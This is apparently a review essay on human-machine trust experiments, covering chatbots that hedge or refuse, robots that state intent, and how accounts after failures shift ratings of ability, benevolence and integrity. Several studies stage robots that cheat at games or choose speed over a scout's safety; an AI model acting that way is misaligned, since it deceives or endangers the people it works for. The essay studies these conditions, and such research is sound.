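Appropriate trust was most common in the fairness group, and the effect was statistically significant (p < .001), but people's choices improved only slightly. Adding the first two columns gives the share of dishes for which people submitted an answer at least as close as the other one, which was 77% with the fairness explanations and 75% with the short ones. The fairness group had less undertrust, but its greater overtrust offset that gain.

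The bigger change was in consistency. People's choices contradicted their stated beliefs for about 40% of the dishes in the group with short explanations, compared with 28% in the fairness group. Some of this may come from the tick box. A blank box counted as a belief that one was better than the AI, but a participant might have left it blank because they thought the two were about equal. Some participants also experimented on purpose. One admitted to saying that they trusted the AI but not following it, just to see what would happen.

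Honesty could do best on the trust meter and fairness on appropriate trust because the meter recorded how much people trusted the AI in general, while appropriate trust depended on judging each dish correctly. Someone who sets the meter to 90 and submits the AI's answer every time will overtrust it on every dish where their own guess was closer. The honesty explanations limited the meter's fall after a mistake, but they didn't help people work out when to prefer their own answer. Mehrotra and colleagues suggest that reading about bias made people think harder about the AI's advice, but people's choices improved only slightly, so the benefit was probably limited.

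The study provides some evidence that the higher trust wasn't due to the explanations being more useful. Participants rated how helpful each explanation was, and the honesty effect remained when the analysis held these ratings constant. But participants didn't rate the AI's honesty or goodwill. Mehrotra and colleagues left benevolence out, arguing that it involves an emotional connection that takes time to develop. One person in the honesty group wrote that the AI "mostly talks about being honest" and that they trusted it because they believed it was honest.

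That comment also points to a problem with the design. The honesty explanations began with a claim that honesty is important, so people may have responded to that claim and not to the admission of doubt that followed. The honesty explanations were also more than twice as long as the short ones. In the published examples, the honesty, transparency and fairness explanations all gave an overall confidence of 62.5%, so that number can't explain why the honesty group reacted differently.

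### A robot that can't reach the lift buttons

Admitting a weakness may also make a robot more likeable. Cameron, Loh and colleagues (2016), in *Robot-stated limitations but not intentions promote user assistance*, showed 364 people a 90-second video of a robot guiding a visitor to a laboratory on another floor. The robot couldn't operate the lift, so it asked the visitor to press the buttons. Depending on the version, the robot stated its limitations (for example, "I can't quite reach the buttons"), its intentions (such as calling the lift or going to the laboratory), both, or neither.

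The stated limitations raised the robot's likeability rating from 3.24 to 3.77, a large effect, and willingness to use it from 4.26 to 4.57 on a seven-point scale. The stated intentions raised liking slightly but didn't significantly affect willingness. Despite the paper's title, participants only watched someone else help a robot, and the questions about willingness included whether the robot seemed fun and whether they would use it in an unfamiliar building.

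Participants also rated the robot on 16 words connected with trust. "Honest", "honorable", "loyal" and "trustworthy" formed one factor, so the study can't separate honesty from loyalty. Words such as "capable" and "reliable" formed another. Neither score changed significantly when the robot stated its limitations. Liking, which was measured separately, was the only one of these that clearly rose.

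Liking statistically accounted for the increase in willingness. The estimated effect through liking was 0.56 points, larger than the total increase of 0.31. This suggests that, among people who liked the robot equally, those who heard about its limitations were slightly less willing to use it. An experimenter who had asked only about willingness could have mistaken the effect of liking for a gain in trust.

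This robot had little chance to prove its honesty. It admitted that it couldn't press a button, but anyone could already see that. By contrast, a drone that admits doubt about a radar gives its pilot information they might not otherwise have had. The robot also said "good thing you're here to do that for me", which viewers may have liked simply because it was friendly.

### Chatbots that refuse, hedge or correct themselves

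A language model can admit doubt most plainly by refusing to answer. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 people an AI system's responses to 18 questions. The system refused zero, two or four times, and some refusals came with a reason, such as conflicting information. Participants rated the accuracy of each answer and, at the end, the system as a whole.

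Refusing to answer didn't improve the system's overall rating, which was about the same in every group, or make people think its other answers were more accurate. People were less satisfied with refusals than with false answers, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. Giving a reason made refusals more acceptable when the system refused twice, but not when it refused four times. People who particularly disliked uncertainty rated the system 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale if it sometimes refused.

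Participants were right not to think better of the remaining answers. Nahar and colleagues made half of them false in every group, so the system that refused some questions was no more accurate on the rest than the one that always answered. A system that refused only when it would otherwise have been wrong might have been rated more highly. The overall rating also had no separate measure of honesty. It averaged 13 items on warmth, competence, trust, usefulness and future use, which all formed one factor.

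People sometimes describe an admission as honest. In an experiment with 120 people (Sen and Lee, 2026, *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*), a friendly chatbot made a false claim about food or sleep, and then either the same chatbot, an expert chatbot or a web page corrected it. People who heard the chatbot correct itself rated its trustworthiness at 5.59 out of 7, compared with about 4.8 in the other groups, and one wrote that correcting its own statements made it "appear more honest". All three corrections changed people's beliefs about the false claim equally well, so the higher rating didn't come from a more effective correction.

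In Sen and Lee's results, ratings of the chatbot's expertise rose about as much as ratings of its trustworthiness. This makes sense because a chatbot that finds its own mistake has shown some skill as well as candour. Admitting doubt before answering doesn't show the same skill. The results therefore don't show that a confidence report would raise perceived honesty, and the credibility ratings didn't measure goodwill separately.

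A submissive style may slightly increase perceived goodwill. In *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026), people rated chatbots with a submissive style 0.21 points more benevolent than those with an authoritative style, a difference at the edge of statistical significance (p = .05). The researchers varied the chatbots' style but not their stated confidence. A chatbot can sound submissive while claiming certainty or authoritative while admitting doubt, so this result doesn't show how admitting uncertainty affects perceived goodwill.

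Two experiments varied expressed doubt and measured perceived competence, honesty and benevolence. *I'm Not Sure, But…*, a study of hedged medical answers, found weak evidence of a drop in competence ratings and none of a drop in the other two. We would expect this pattern if people treat doubt mainly as information about competence.

*How the chatbot earns your Trust* (Witten, 2025) describes a small experiment with 24 people by three students at Aalborg University. Their chatbot answered trivia questions in either a confident or a doubtful style, and called itself either "I" or "the system". Confident wording raised ratings of its competence. Some participants thought doubt made it seem more honest, human and humble, and one said that "I'm not sure" had "felt honest". Others lost trust when the chatbot was too assertive.

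The ratings of honesty and goodwill support the prediction less than these remarks do. The doubtful chatbot was rated higher on integrity when it said "I" than when it said "the system", but it expressed doubt in both cases, so this comparison only tests the choice of pronoun. No wording significantly changed its benevolence ratings, although with only 24 participants the students could have missed a modest effect. They also didn't vary what the chatbot's maker stood to gain from the doubt, so participants had no particular reason to take "I'm not sure" as a sign of goodwill.

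## Experiments on machines that state whose interests they serve

Statements of intent, such as "I will put your safety ahead of my own," are the self-reports that bear most directly on people's beliefs about a machine's benevolence, whether they come from the machine or from someone describing it. People have to infer much more about a machine's goodwill when it admits doubt. Much of the research comes from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, which has studied how people react to robots that can use force.

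### A security robot that would sacrifice itself

*Trusting Autonomous Security Robots* (2021) describes an experiment in which 320 people watched a video of a robot guarding an entrance. The robot checked each visitor's credentials, let in those it could verify, and told anyone else to return to the security checkpoint. It used a non-lethal weapon on one of the three visitors, who was working with the researchers. The video showed a real robot confronting a real person, which was an improvement on earlier studies that had mostly used still pictures or games.

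The researchers varied the robot's reliability at two levels and its stated social intent across four statements, which made eight groups. One of the four intents was self-sacrifice, meaning the robot would accept harm to itself for the sake of people. Lyons and colleagues call this perhaps the quintessential form of benevolence.

Reliability affected both trust and perceived trustworthiness, but according to the paper's summary, stated intent affected only trustworthiness. In their review, Lyons and colleagues add that participants gave higher benevolence and integrity ratings when the stated intent was self-sacrifice than when it was one of the others. They mention no difference in ability ratings. Lyons, Hobbs and colleagues (2023) later wrote in *Responsible (use of) AI* that self-sacrificial framing can raise trust as well as trustworthiness, but the experiment's summary doesn't support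 the claim about trust.

A statement could easily improve people's beliefs about a robot without producing a detectable change in trust. If the groups were equal, about 80 people heard each statement. Suppose self-sacrifice raised benevolence ratings by half a standard deviation, and trust rose by 0.37 times as much. (The 0.37 is Razin and Feigh's partial correlation between trust and beliefs about a machine's support for one's goals, used here as a rough guide.) Trust would then rise by about 0.19 standard deviations. The standard error of a difference between two groups of 80 is:

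√(1/80 + 1/80) = 0.16 standard deviations

A comparison of the two groups would detect a rise this small only about one time in five. The comparison of reliable and unreliable robots was more sensitive because it had 160 people on each side.

The higher benevolence ratings are the least surprising result. Someone who has just heard that a robot would sacrifice itself for people can rate its concern for others by repeating what they heard. The rating shows that they noticed the statement and didn't reject it outright, but not that they would risk anything by relying on it.

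The integrity result may have little to do with honesty. Gallimore and colleagues used the integrity item "I like the robot's values" in their earlier study with the same kind of video. A person who admires self-sacrifice would agree with that item without knowing whether the robot's messages were truthful. Integrity in Mayer and colleagues' sense also requires keeping to admirable principles as well as stating them, and viewers of a short video can't check whether the robot does.

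This scenario also makes it hard to separate beliefs about the robot's reliability from beliefs about its goodwill, because a robot that fires at an authorised visitor has both made an error and hurt an innocent person. Gallimore and colleagues deliberately left it unclear whether the robot was at fault or the confused visitor, who had come closer to scan his badge again. A viewer who blames the robot might call it incompetent, callous or both. An experiment that varied reliability in a harmless job, such as sorting parcels, would separate the two beliefs better.

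The researchers also asked whether people would endorse using such a robot, and participants were more favourable to its use in military settings than in public ones. The paper suggests that telling the public about a robot's intent could increase acceptance. That is reasonable, but the experiment's finding was only that stated intent changed perceived trustworthiness. People may also have different interests in mind in each setting. They may picture the robot protecting the people inside a military base, but picture themselves as the man with the badge when the robot is in a shopping street. A robot can be benevolent towards one of these groups at the other's expense, so a statement of intent has to specify whom the robot would protect.

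### Intent needs authority behind it

In a second experiment, Lyons, Jessup and Vo (2024) varied both the robot's intent and its decision authority, meaning how far it could decide for itself what to do. They recruited 340 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants trusted the robot more when its described intent was benevolent than when it was self-protective. Several interactions between intent and authority suggested that intent matters most when the robot has discretion to act on it. As in the earlier experiment, people preferred to see the robot in a military setting.

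An armed robot at a gate is alarming if its priority is protecting itself. That alarm could explain the whole difference in trust between the benevolent and self-protective descriptions, so the comparison doesn't show that benevolent words raise trust. A third description that gave the robot's job but not its intent would show how much of the difference came from reassurance and how much from alarm. This matters to designers, who are unlikely to be choosing between a benevolent message and a selfish one.

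Lyons, Hobbs and colleagues illustrate why authority should matter with a rescue robot that finds a victim and says it wants to help, but then drives past because it has no authority to leave its programmed route. They expect the victim to react badly. We usually assume that a person who offers help is free to give it, but a machine may not be, and its human partner may not know that.

A simple calculation gives the pattern that the experiment found. Let *a* be the share of situations in which the robot can choose its own action. In the rest, it follows a fixed program. Then:

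P(help) = *a* × P(help | robot chooses) + (1 − *a*) × P(help | fixed program)

Suppose a benevolent robot would choose to help 90% of the time and a self-protective one 40% of the time, while the fixed program produces help 50% of the time.

| Share of situations in which the robot chooses | Chance of help, benevolent robot | Chance of help, self-protective robot | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
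| None | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Half | 70% | 45% | 25 points |
| All | 90% | 40% | 50 points |

A person who believes both the statement and the description of the robot's authority should therefore care about intent only as far as the robot can act on it. This is a practical consequence of the distinction between automation and autonomy. Because the calculation concerns how much help people should expect, it predicts an interaction between the statement and the robot's authority for trust but doesn't predict one for the benevolence belief. The victim might accept that the rescue robot, or at least its makers, meant well and still be right not to count on it.

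Fear could produce a similar interaction. People may find an armed robot more frightening the more it decides for itself, and so want more reassurance about its intent. In the calculation, more authority makes a benevolent robot more trustworthy because the chance of help rises from 50% to 90%. If fear is the explanation, more authority lowers trust in every robot, but lowers it less when the robot is benevolent. Both explanations fit the finding that the benefit of stated intent was greatest at the highest level of authority. The two explanations could be distinguished by comparing trust in benevolent robots that have little authority with trust in those that have a lot.

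Some people evidently want machines to have this kind of authority. Lyons and colleagues mention a survey on autonomous weapons in which most respondents thought a robot should be able to refuse an order that broke the rules of engagement. They also cite evidence that people blame a robot more for an error as its autonomy increases. Blame differs from a belief about benevolence, but the same logic applies to both, because people can infer more about whoever performed an action if they could have done something else.

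### Supportive messages from a wingman

The security-robot studies involved onlookers, but in a study closer to the case of the pilot and the drone, students acting as pilots worked with a simulated autonomous wingman that sent them messages in ordinary language. *Trust Research in AFRL* (Lyons, 2021) lists an experiment on supportive messages in such a scenario among the projects led by AFRL researcher April Rose Panganiban. According to Lyons and colleagues' review, messages that emphasised benevolent intentions reduced the students' workload and improved their view of the team's collaboration.

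The fall in workload fits Lyons and colleagues' hypothesis that pilots who doubt a wingman's benevolence will keep checking on it. But a supportive message usually contains practical information too. The review's example, "I can see you are struggling with this task so I will help you," expresses goodwill but also tells the pilot that the drone has detected the problem and will deal with it. A pilot who thought the drone had no goodwill could still stop worrying about the task. To isolate the effect of goodwill, the researchers would need to compare this message with one that gives the same information without the warmth, such as "Reassigning this task to the drone."

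Less checking is also an advantage only if the drone is reliable. If a friendly message leads a student to relax and the drone then wanders off, the student has relied on it too much, which Parasuraman and Riley call misuse. Workload and perceived collaboration can both improve while this happens, and neither measures how competent or benevolent the student thinks the drone is.

Benevolence may also matter less to people than other qualities of a good teammate. One model in the review describes a machine teammate as having agency, benevolence, interdependence, rich communication, synchrony and a focus on the team. In a test of the model, people read stories about technologies that were high or low on these qualities. Interdependence, rich communication and team focus were each uniquely related to people's commitment to the technology, but the review doesn't report the same for benevolence.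 Benevolence could still matter, because if benevolent machines in the stories also seemed focused on the team, the analysis may not have separated the effects of the two. Even so, the result gives some reason to doubt that adding kind words to a drone's messages would do much if the drone communicated poorly in other ways.

Lyons and colleagues point out that to offer help at the right moment, a machine must recognise that the person is failing at a task and know which action would help. They found little research on algorithms for this. An offer of help to a pilot who is doing well could seem insulting and would suggest that the drone judges situations badly.

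### Cars that share the driver's priorities

A machine can also state its priorities without claiming to care about anyone. *Trusting Automation Technology for Safer Roads* (Verberne, Ham and Midden, 2012) tested this with adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed automatically. Verberne and colleagues expected people to trust a car more if its goals resembled their own, based on a theory that we trust people and institutions whose values and goals are similar to ours.

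The 61 participants ranked three driving goals: comfort, energy efficiency and speed. Each participant then read descriptions of three cruise control systems. One only advised the driver when to accelerate or brake, another took over and told the driver what it was doing, and the third took over without giving any information. All three systems had the participant's own ranking for half the participants and the reverse ranking for the others, so a driver in the second group who cared most about comfort read about systems that put comfort last.

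| Systems | Average trustworthiness (1 to 7) |
| --- | --- |
| Shared the driver's ranking | 4.40 |
| Reversed the driver's ranking | 3.95 |
| Advice only | 4.78 |
| Took over and gave information | 4.10 |
| Took over without information | 3.65 |

Shared goals raised trustworthiness by nearly half a standard deviation, but this was significant only because the researchers used a one-sided test. A two-sided test would have given a p-value of about .07. Participants also found the systems with shared goals more acceptable than the others (0.58 versus −0.10 on a scale from −2 to +2, p < .01). Verberne and colleagues had found the same pattern in an earlier experiment, but safety was one of the goals there, so people might simply have preferred safe cars to unsafe ones, an explanation that the later experiment ruled out.

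The trustworthiness score came from seven items based on Jian and colleagues' scale, which mixes suspicion of a system's intent with suspicion of its output. A change in the score therefore can't show whether people changed their beliefs about the system's benevolence or its competence. A driver who wants to save fuel might think that a system built for speed has the wrong aims, or that it is bad at saving fuel. These beliefs are hard to separate even in principle, because competence is the ability to do a task, and the driver wants the system to do a different task from the one it was built for.

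How much the car took over mattered more than whether it shared the driver's goals. Trustworthiness was 1.13 points higher for the system that only gave advice than for the one that took over silently. If a system's intent matters only when it has authority to act, shared goals should have made more difference for the systems that took over, but there was no significant interaction. This is weak evidence against the idea, because the sample was small and none of these systems had the kind of discretion that Lyons, Jessup and Vo studied. A cruise control that brakes by itself according to a fixed ranking controls the car but doesn't choose its aims.

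To see how a difference in priorities affects a driver, suppose the driver gives comfort a weight of 0.5, fuel economy 0.3 and speed 0.2, while the car gives them 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. (Reversing a ranking of three goals doesn't move the middle one, so Verberne and colleagues' mismatched drivers and cars still agreed about that goal.) The car can drive gently or briskly, and each style gets a score out of ten for each goal. Multiplying each score by the driver's weight for that goal and adding the results gives the style's value to the driver; the car's weights give its value to the car.

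| Driving style | Comfort | Fuel economy | Speed | Value to the driver | Value to the car |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gentle | 9 | 7 | 3 | 7.2 | 5.4 |
| Brisk | 3 | 5 | 9 | 4.8 | 6.6 |

The car drives briskly and flawlessly, but the driver gets 4.8 when 7.2 was available. Better driving software wouldn't help, because the loss comes from the car's priorities. On an empty road where a steady pace scores 8 on every measure, a car with either set of priorities would choose the steady pace, so the driver couldn't tell which priorities it had.

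In the experiment, the description told participants that the car had the driver's ranking, but a real car would have to learn it. Lyons and colleagues describe inverse reinforcement learning, in which software infers from a person's decisions the weights that would explain them. Most versions assume that these weights stay the same, but a driver may prefer comfort on a Sunday and speed when late for work on a Monday. The review reports one newer algorithm that can track changing preferences in real time. If a car bases its claim to share the driver's goals on last month's driving, the claim can match what the car learned and still be out of date.

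People also react to the priorities that a machine reveals by acting. Lyons, Hobbs and colleagues cite studies by Sundvall and colleagues in which people blamed a robot more harshly than a human for the same choice, such as rescuing two boaters who had caused an accident instead of the one innocent victim. They also cite research in which people judged robot nurses more negatively than human nurses for forcing medication on a patient. The nurse may well have been serving the patient's interests while overriding the patient's wishes, so disapproval needn't mean that people doubted its benevolence. But both results suggest that people judge a machine more harshly than a person when it acts on a priority they dislike. Designers who publish a machine's priorities therefore can't assume that people will accept them because a human professional could defend the same ones.

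### Declaring a goal and acting on it

In the experiments on decision authority and cruise control, the researchers described the machine's intent, and participants had no particular reason to doubt the description. The results therefore show how people feel about a machine once they accept that it has a certain aim. They don't show whether people would believe the machine's own statement of its aim, and a maker has obvious reasons to have every product say that it puts the customer first.

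Suppose a user thinks there is a 50% chance that a machine serves their interests. Every machine that does so says "Your safety comes first", and so do 90% of those that don't, because saying it is free. Hearing the statement should then raise the user's belief only to:

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.53

The statement is stronger evidence when lying would cost the maker more. If customers could sue over false statements, for example, and only 20% of the other machines made them, the same statement would raise the belief to 0.83.

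A machine's behaviour in a real conflict is much better evidence than its statement. Suppose that when the user's safety conflicts with another goal, a machine that serves the user protects them 95% of the time, and one that doesn't still protects them 30% of the time. A user who starts with a probability of 0.53 that the machine serves them should move to 0.78 if it protects them and to 0.07 if it doesn't. One clear failure should therefore outweigh the statement, although a user who thinks the failure might have been an accident should drop less far.

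But such conflicts may be rare. If one arises on 5% of trips, a driver has a 36% chance of seeing none in 20 trips (0.95 to the power of 20). During those trips, the driver gets much evidence of the machine's competence but has only its statement as evidence of whose interests it serves.

None of the security-robot or cruise-control participants depended on the machine or had anything to lose if its statement was false, so by Mayer and colleagues' definition they had little to trust it with. Gallimore and colleagues deliberately chose onlookers to get public opinion without the bias of having dealt with the robot directly. That suits a study of whether the public would accept such robots, but is less suited to predicting what a pilot would do. The students with the simulated wingman shared a task with it, but their lives didn't depend on its loyalty.

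Lyons, Hobbs and colleagues warn that a machine that states a shared goal must pursue it, or people may conclude that it is trying to exploit them. This prediction is plausible, but none of these experiments tested it. A test would tell participants that a machine puts their safety first, then have it visibly do so for some of them and not for others. Another group would see the same failure from a machine that had made no promise. If broken promises do extra damage, people should think worse of the machine that promised, especially on honesty. In an experiment described in the next section, people see at least the failure, when a robot chooses speed over a person's safety.

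Even consistent behaviour may not settle what people believe about a machine. Lyons, Hobbs and colleagues say it is unclear whether people will attribute a machine's helpful behaviour to benevolent intentions or just to its programming. They also object to describing machines as having their own ethics, because it encourages people to expect moral judgement from software that has none. A message such as "I care about your safety" invites that expectation. Designers could make the same promise with "This drone's software ranks your safety above the target", which leaves the responsibility with whoever wrote the ranking.

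### Whether stated intent changes beliefs about competence

A pilot who hears that a drone will protect them might also start to think that it flies well. This is plausible because the two beliefs are correlated in questionnaire studies, but the correlation doesn't show that changing one changes the other.

The experiments on stated intent provide no good evidence that a machine's stated aims change beliefs about its competence. The 2021 security-robot study is the most informative because it measured the grounds for trust separately. The differences that Lyons and colleagues report from it are in benevolence and integrity, which is consistent with people judging the robot's skill separately from its stated aims, but doesn't establish that ability ratings stayed the same. The cruise-control study combined the grounds for trust in one score, and perceived collaboration with a wingman could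 improve because of beliefs about either competence or benevolence.

There are also reasons to expect any spillover to be small. Suppose a person thinks that 70% of the machines built to serve their users are capable, against 50% of other machines, because makers who care about users test more carefully. If the person thinks there is an even chance that a machine serves its user, the chance that it is capable is 60%. A statement that raises the first belief from 0.5 to 0.8 changes the second to:

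0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.66

So a large change in the benevolence belief raises the competence belief by only six points, and a study with 80 people in each group could easily miss that effect.

A machine's promise to protect people could also lower ratings of its ability. A guard robot that would let itself be wrecked rather than hurt a visitor may strike some people as a poor guard, and a drone that always turns back for its pilot will hit fewer targets. A commander and a pilot could hear the same promise and draw opposite conclusions about how well the drone does its job. If half the participants in an experiment reasoned like the commander and half like the pilot, the average ability rating might not change.

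Liking a robot can raise all its ratings, so it would be better to ask people to predict a result that the robot's goodwill can't affect, such as how many of the next 100 badges it will read correctly. If people who heard the statement about self-sacrifice predicted 95 and people who heard nothing predicted 90, the statement would have raised the first group's estimate of the robot's competence. That increase would be a mistake unless caring makers build better badge readers.

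## Experiments on what a machine says after it fails

A scout is following a robot along a forest track when a bomb goes off a few metres ahead. The robot may have failed to detect the bomb, which could indicate poor skill, or it may have saved time by taking a route it had identified as risky, which could indicate that it gives the scout's safety too little priority. The explosion looks the same to the scout in both cases, so what the robot says next can determine which explanation the scout believes, whether or not the robot's statement is true.

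In an online experiment on robots' technical failures, Zhang (2021) collected 743 observations and found that the line between failures of competence and failures of integrity was less clear-cut for robots than for people. A robot's manner may also affect how people interpret its errors. Humanoid.guide's *Pepper study finds expressive errors erode humanoid robot trust* describes an experiment in which 50 people made joint decisions with a humanoid robot that sometimes interrupted them or made illogical suggestions. With some people the robot gestured, nodded and made eye contact, and with others it stayed still. According to George Mason University, errors by the expressive robot increased activity in brain regions associated with social reasoning. The researchers suggest that people felt let down by a social partner, rather than seeing a technical glitch. They inferred this from brain activity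 and hormone levels, and asking people directly about the robot's intentions would test it better.

### An error or a choice

Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, staged the explosion in a computer game. Their 44 participants were students with an average age of 22.6. Each went on two missions as a military scout, searching a forest or a deserted village for enemy troops as thoroughly and quickly as possible. A partner who could detect explosives led the way. Half the students had a four-legged robot as their partner on both missions, and half had a human soldier. An experimenter in the next room controlled both characters, but the students with the robot thought it was acting by itself.

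On each mission, the partner first led the student safely around an explosive. Later a bomb went off ahead of them, which was startling but did no damage in the game. On one mission, the partner then said it had failed to advise the student correctly because its sensor was too weak to detect the bomb. On the other, it said it had recommended the quickest route because they were losing time. Both explanations included the words "I know this exposed you to danger".

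The students rated the partner's ability, benevolence and integrity from 1 to 5 at three points: after the first success, after the explosion, and after the partner had given its account and a further instruction. At the third point, they didn't yet know whether the new instruction was sound. One of the benevolence items was "I believe that my partner would act in my best interest". The table combines the results for human and robot partners.

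| Partner's account | Belief | After the first success | After the explosion | After the account |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missed the bomb | Ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Missed the bomb | Benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Missed the bomb | Integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Chose the faster route | Ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Chose the faster route | Benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Chose the faster route | Integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

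Before the partner explained the explosion, the students took it mainly as a sign of inability, and their ratings of the partner's ability fell about twice as far as their ratings of its benevolence and integrity. When the partner said it had missed the bomb, all three ratings rose significantly, and benevolence and integrity returned almost to where they had started. When it said it had chosen the faster route, ability partly recovered, integrity barely moved, and benevolence fell by another half point (p = .002). After the two explanations, benevolence ratings differed by 1.1 points and ability ratings by only 0.2.

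This is some of the best evidence that a self-report can change beliefs about a machine's benevolence separately from beliefs about its competence, because the students had seen the same event in both cases. It doesn't show how much trust either account repaired, since every partner explained itself and some of the recovery might have happened anyway as the students calmed down.

The wording may also have widened the gap. Only the partner that blamed its sensor said "I failed", which Kox and colleagues suggest worked as an apology, while the other partner defended its decision. If that partner had admitted choosing badly and promised to put the student's safety first, its benevolence rating might have recovered too.

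The students had orders to work quickly, so the partner that chose speed was pursuing a shared goal rather than a selfish one, but it gave speed a higher priority than they would have liked. Kox and colleagues chose this scenario because they consider it unrealistic for machines to cheat or grab money, as the robots in other researchers' studies mostly did.

The integrity ratings are harder to explain. Admitting to an unpopular choice is good evidence of honesty, because a partner that wanted to look good would have kept quiet about it. Yet the admission barely raised the integrity rating, even though one of the scale's four items was about the partner's honesty, while blaming the sensor raised it by 0.8 points. The students may not have considered that either account could be false. They may also have rated the partner lower for breaking a principle they cared about, that a guide shouldn't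 risk someone's life to save time, and this could have cancelled any credit for honesty.

Contrary to what Kox and colleagues had expected, mentioning a weak sensor did not hold back the recovery in perceived ability. A possible reason is that some students, in their written answers, separated the partner from its equipment. One wrote of the robot, "It bases its decisions on what its sensors detect." That separation makes sense for a soldier carrying a detector, but a robot's sensor is part of the robot, so someone who relies on the robot also relies on the sensor.

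Students rated the human and robot partners almost the same throughout. Both averaged 2.7 for benevolence after the choice account and 3.8 after the error account. This is only weak evidence that people judge humans and robots alike, because both partners were on-screen characters who gave one-way audio messages, and a simple comparison of two groups of 22 can reliably detect only a large difference, of about 0.85 standard deviations. The questions were also about "my partner", so a student who gave the robot a lower benevolence rating may have been blaming whoever programmed its priorities.

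### Whether people would still follow the robot

The students had to follow their partner, so the experiment couldn't measure reliance. They did rate whether they would take the same partner on another mission. The ratings averaged about 3.0 after the error account and 2.5 after the choice account. This difference wasn't significant, though a larger study might find an effect. The choice account clearly damaged beliefs about benevolence but had no clear effect on willingness to work with the partner again.

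*Red or Blue Door* (2024) was meant to measure people's behavior as they searched a virtual-reality maze with an autonomous drone. In each room, the 75 participants could follow the drone's advice or ignore it. The researchers wanted to compare a drone that made errors with one that made unwelcome choices, and to test whether knowing about its abilities or intentions beforehand would reduce the negative effects. But so few people followed the drone that the researchers couldn't run their planned analyses. The paper reports only compliance rates and participants' comments, and draws no conclusion about how error, choice or prior knowledge affect trust or compliance.

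Low compliance is a particular problem in these experiments because someone who ignores the drone's advice can't be let down by it. Kox (2025), in *Maintaining Human-AI Trust*, also mentions technical difficulties. Kox leaves open what people will do when they have regained their belief in a robot's ability but not in its benevolence. The answer could depend on the task. For example, a scout might follow such a robot across open ground when there is plenty of time, but refuse when the mission is running late.

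### Seeming capable and seeming likeable

Explaining a mistake and apologising for it can have different effects even when nobody suspects the machine of bad priorities. In *The effect of social-cognitive recovery strategies on likability, capability and trust*, Cameron, de Saille and colleagues (2021) showed 326 people a video of a guide robot that led a visitor out of a lift on the wrong floor and returned to the lift after a short detour. Depending on the version, the robot apologised, pointed out the signs that it was on the wrong floor, did both, or said nothing about the mistake.

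| Rating | Without apology | With apology | Without explanation | With explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Likeability (1 to 5) | 3.38 | 3.67 | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Capability (1 to 5) | 3.81 | 3.56 | 3.60 | 3.78 |
| Intention to use (1 to 7) | 4.24 | 4.57 | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The explanation made the robot seem more capable. The apology made it seem less capable but more likeable, and made people more willing to use it. All these effects were small. The apology's effect resembles the result for the robot that couldn't reach the lift buttons, which gained mainly in likeability. Neither message changed ratings of the robot's integrity, which combined the words "loyal", "honorable" and "honest". The study didn't measure benevolence separately.

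Different comparisons may explain why this result seems to conflict with the bomb experiment. There, ability ratings rose after an account that sounded like an apology, but the students' ratings had just collapsed and the rise was measured from that low point. Cameron and colleagues compared the apologetic robot with one that made the same mistake and didn't apologise. Some viewers may hardly have noticed the wrong floor until the robot said sorry.

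Kox, Kerstholt and colleagues (2021), in *Trust repair in human-agent teams*, separated regret from explanation more carefully. Their 66 participants, mostly students, played a shooting game in which they were short of ammunition and trying to get back to base. A robot told them the way was clear, but they ran into an enemy. Every robot then admitted that its advice had been wrong. Some added that they were really sorry, some explained that the enemy had been carrying an ally's weapon, and some did both.

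Average trust fell from 5.06 to 4.01 on a seven-point scale, then rose to 4.44. The rise was statistically significant only for the robot that expressed regret and explained its mistake (p < .001). Regret alone came close to significance (p = .056), but explanation alone (p = .142) and the bare admission (p = .199) did not. Some participants said afterwards that the explanation reassured them, but others were uneasy to learn that the robot was working at the limit of its abilities.

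The evidence for regret is weaker than it appears from these figures. The group that would hear both regret and an explanation already had unusually low trust before the robot gave either, so it had more room to recover. It also ended with less trust than the group that heard only the bare admission. The messages did not significantly affect whether people said they would take the robot's next piece of advice. Because the trust score combined competence, benevolence and integrity, regret could have raised any one of them.

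Few repair studies report benevolence separately. One exception is *Trust regulation in Social Robotics*, where a robot that showed awareness of the situation seemed significantly more benevolent than a baseline robot.

Repeated failures can make all these messages less effective. In *Three Strikes and you are out!* (Esterwood and Robert, 2023), people worked with a robot that made several mistakes and tried to repair trust with apologies, denials, explanations or promises. According to the World Economic Forum (2023), the study had 240 participants, and none of the four messages fully restored the robot's trustworthiness after three mistakes. This reaction is sensible if the robot keeps making mistakes, because someone who has seen it break one promise to do better has less reason to believe the next.

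### Mistakes and moral violations

Researchers often divide failures into performance violations, such as playing a game badly, and moral violations, such as cheating. A single moral violation usually damages trust more. *Trust in human-robot collaboration* (Nagy, 2023) gives the standard explanation that skilled people sometimes make mistakes, but people with high integrity are expected never to cheat.

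Some invented figures show how strong this effect can be. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a robot is bad at its job. Good robots fail 10% of the time and bad ones 40%. After one failure:

P(bad at its job) = (0.2 × 0.4) / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.50

Suppose they also think there is a 20% chance that the robot is dishonest. Honest robots appear to cheat 1% of the time, perhaps because of a misunderstanding, and dishonest ones cheat 30% of the time. After one apparent case of cheating:

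P(dishonest) = (0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.01) = 0.88

Good behaviour also restores trust more slowly. Five successes in a row would reduce the first probability from 50% to 12%. Passing up five chances to cheat would reduce the second only from 88% to 57%, because dishonest robots often behave well too.

In *Would You Trust Me Now?* (Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf, 2025), people played cooperative games in a laboratory. Their partner, according to the thesis version, was a Pepper robot that either played badly or cheated. Cheating reduced moral trust more, and bad play reduced performance trust more, so people could tell the two kinds of failure apart. The robot then apologised, denied what had happened or offered compensation. Denial caused more discomfort than apology or compensation after both kinds of failure. People generally inclined to trust robots responded better to apologies.

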